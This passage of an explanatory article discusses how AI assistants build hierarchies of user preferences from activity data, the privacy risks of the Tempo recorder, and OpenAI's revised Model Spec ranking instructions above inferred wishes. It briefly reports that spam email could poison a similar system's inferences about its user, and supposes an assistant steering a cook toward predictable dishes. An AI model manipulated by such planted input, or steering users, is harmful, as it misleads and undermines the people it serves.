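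Their paper is a proposal, and they haven't tested a working system. Tempo shows some of the practical difficulties. It stores data on the person's own computer and deletes screenshots that contain details such as card numbers, but it sends the rest to a Google model for analysis. People can pause recording, yet one participant forgot that Tempo was running. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a hierarchy built from weeks of activity can be more sensitive than any single screenshot, and recommend protecting it like a password. Outsiders might also tamper with the hierarchy. Earlier research on a similar system found that spam email could change the system's inferences about its user.

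### Instructions and inferred wishes in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also have to decide how much authority to give a wish that a model has inferred. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

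The Spec ranks instructions through a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. An inferred wish is therefore mainly evidence of what someone means, and has no rank of its own in the chain. If the cook says "no smoothies this week", the assistant should ordinarily follow that, even if it remembers a smoothie every Friday for three months. If the cook says only "the usual, please", the memory helps the assistant work out what they want.

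Before this revision, OpenAI had justified the chain of command by saying that it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. The revised Spec also lists human agency among its five values, meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that steers a cook towards whichever dish is easiest to predict would conflict with that value, even if it never disobeyed an instruction.

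The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match it, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Alice's case is difficult because both of her requests are explicit instructions, so ranking instructions above inferred wishes doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.
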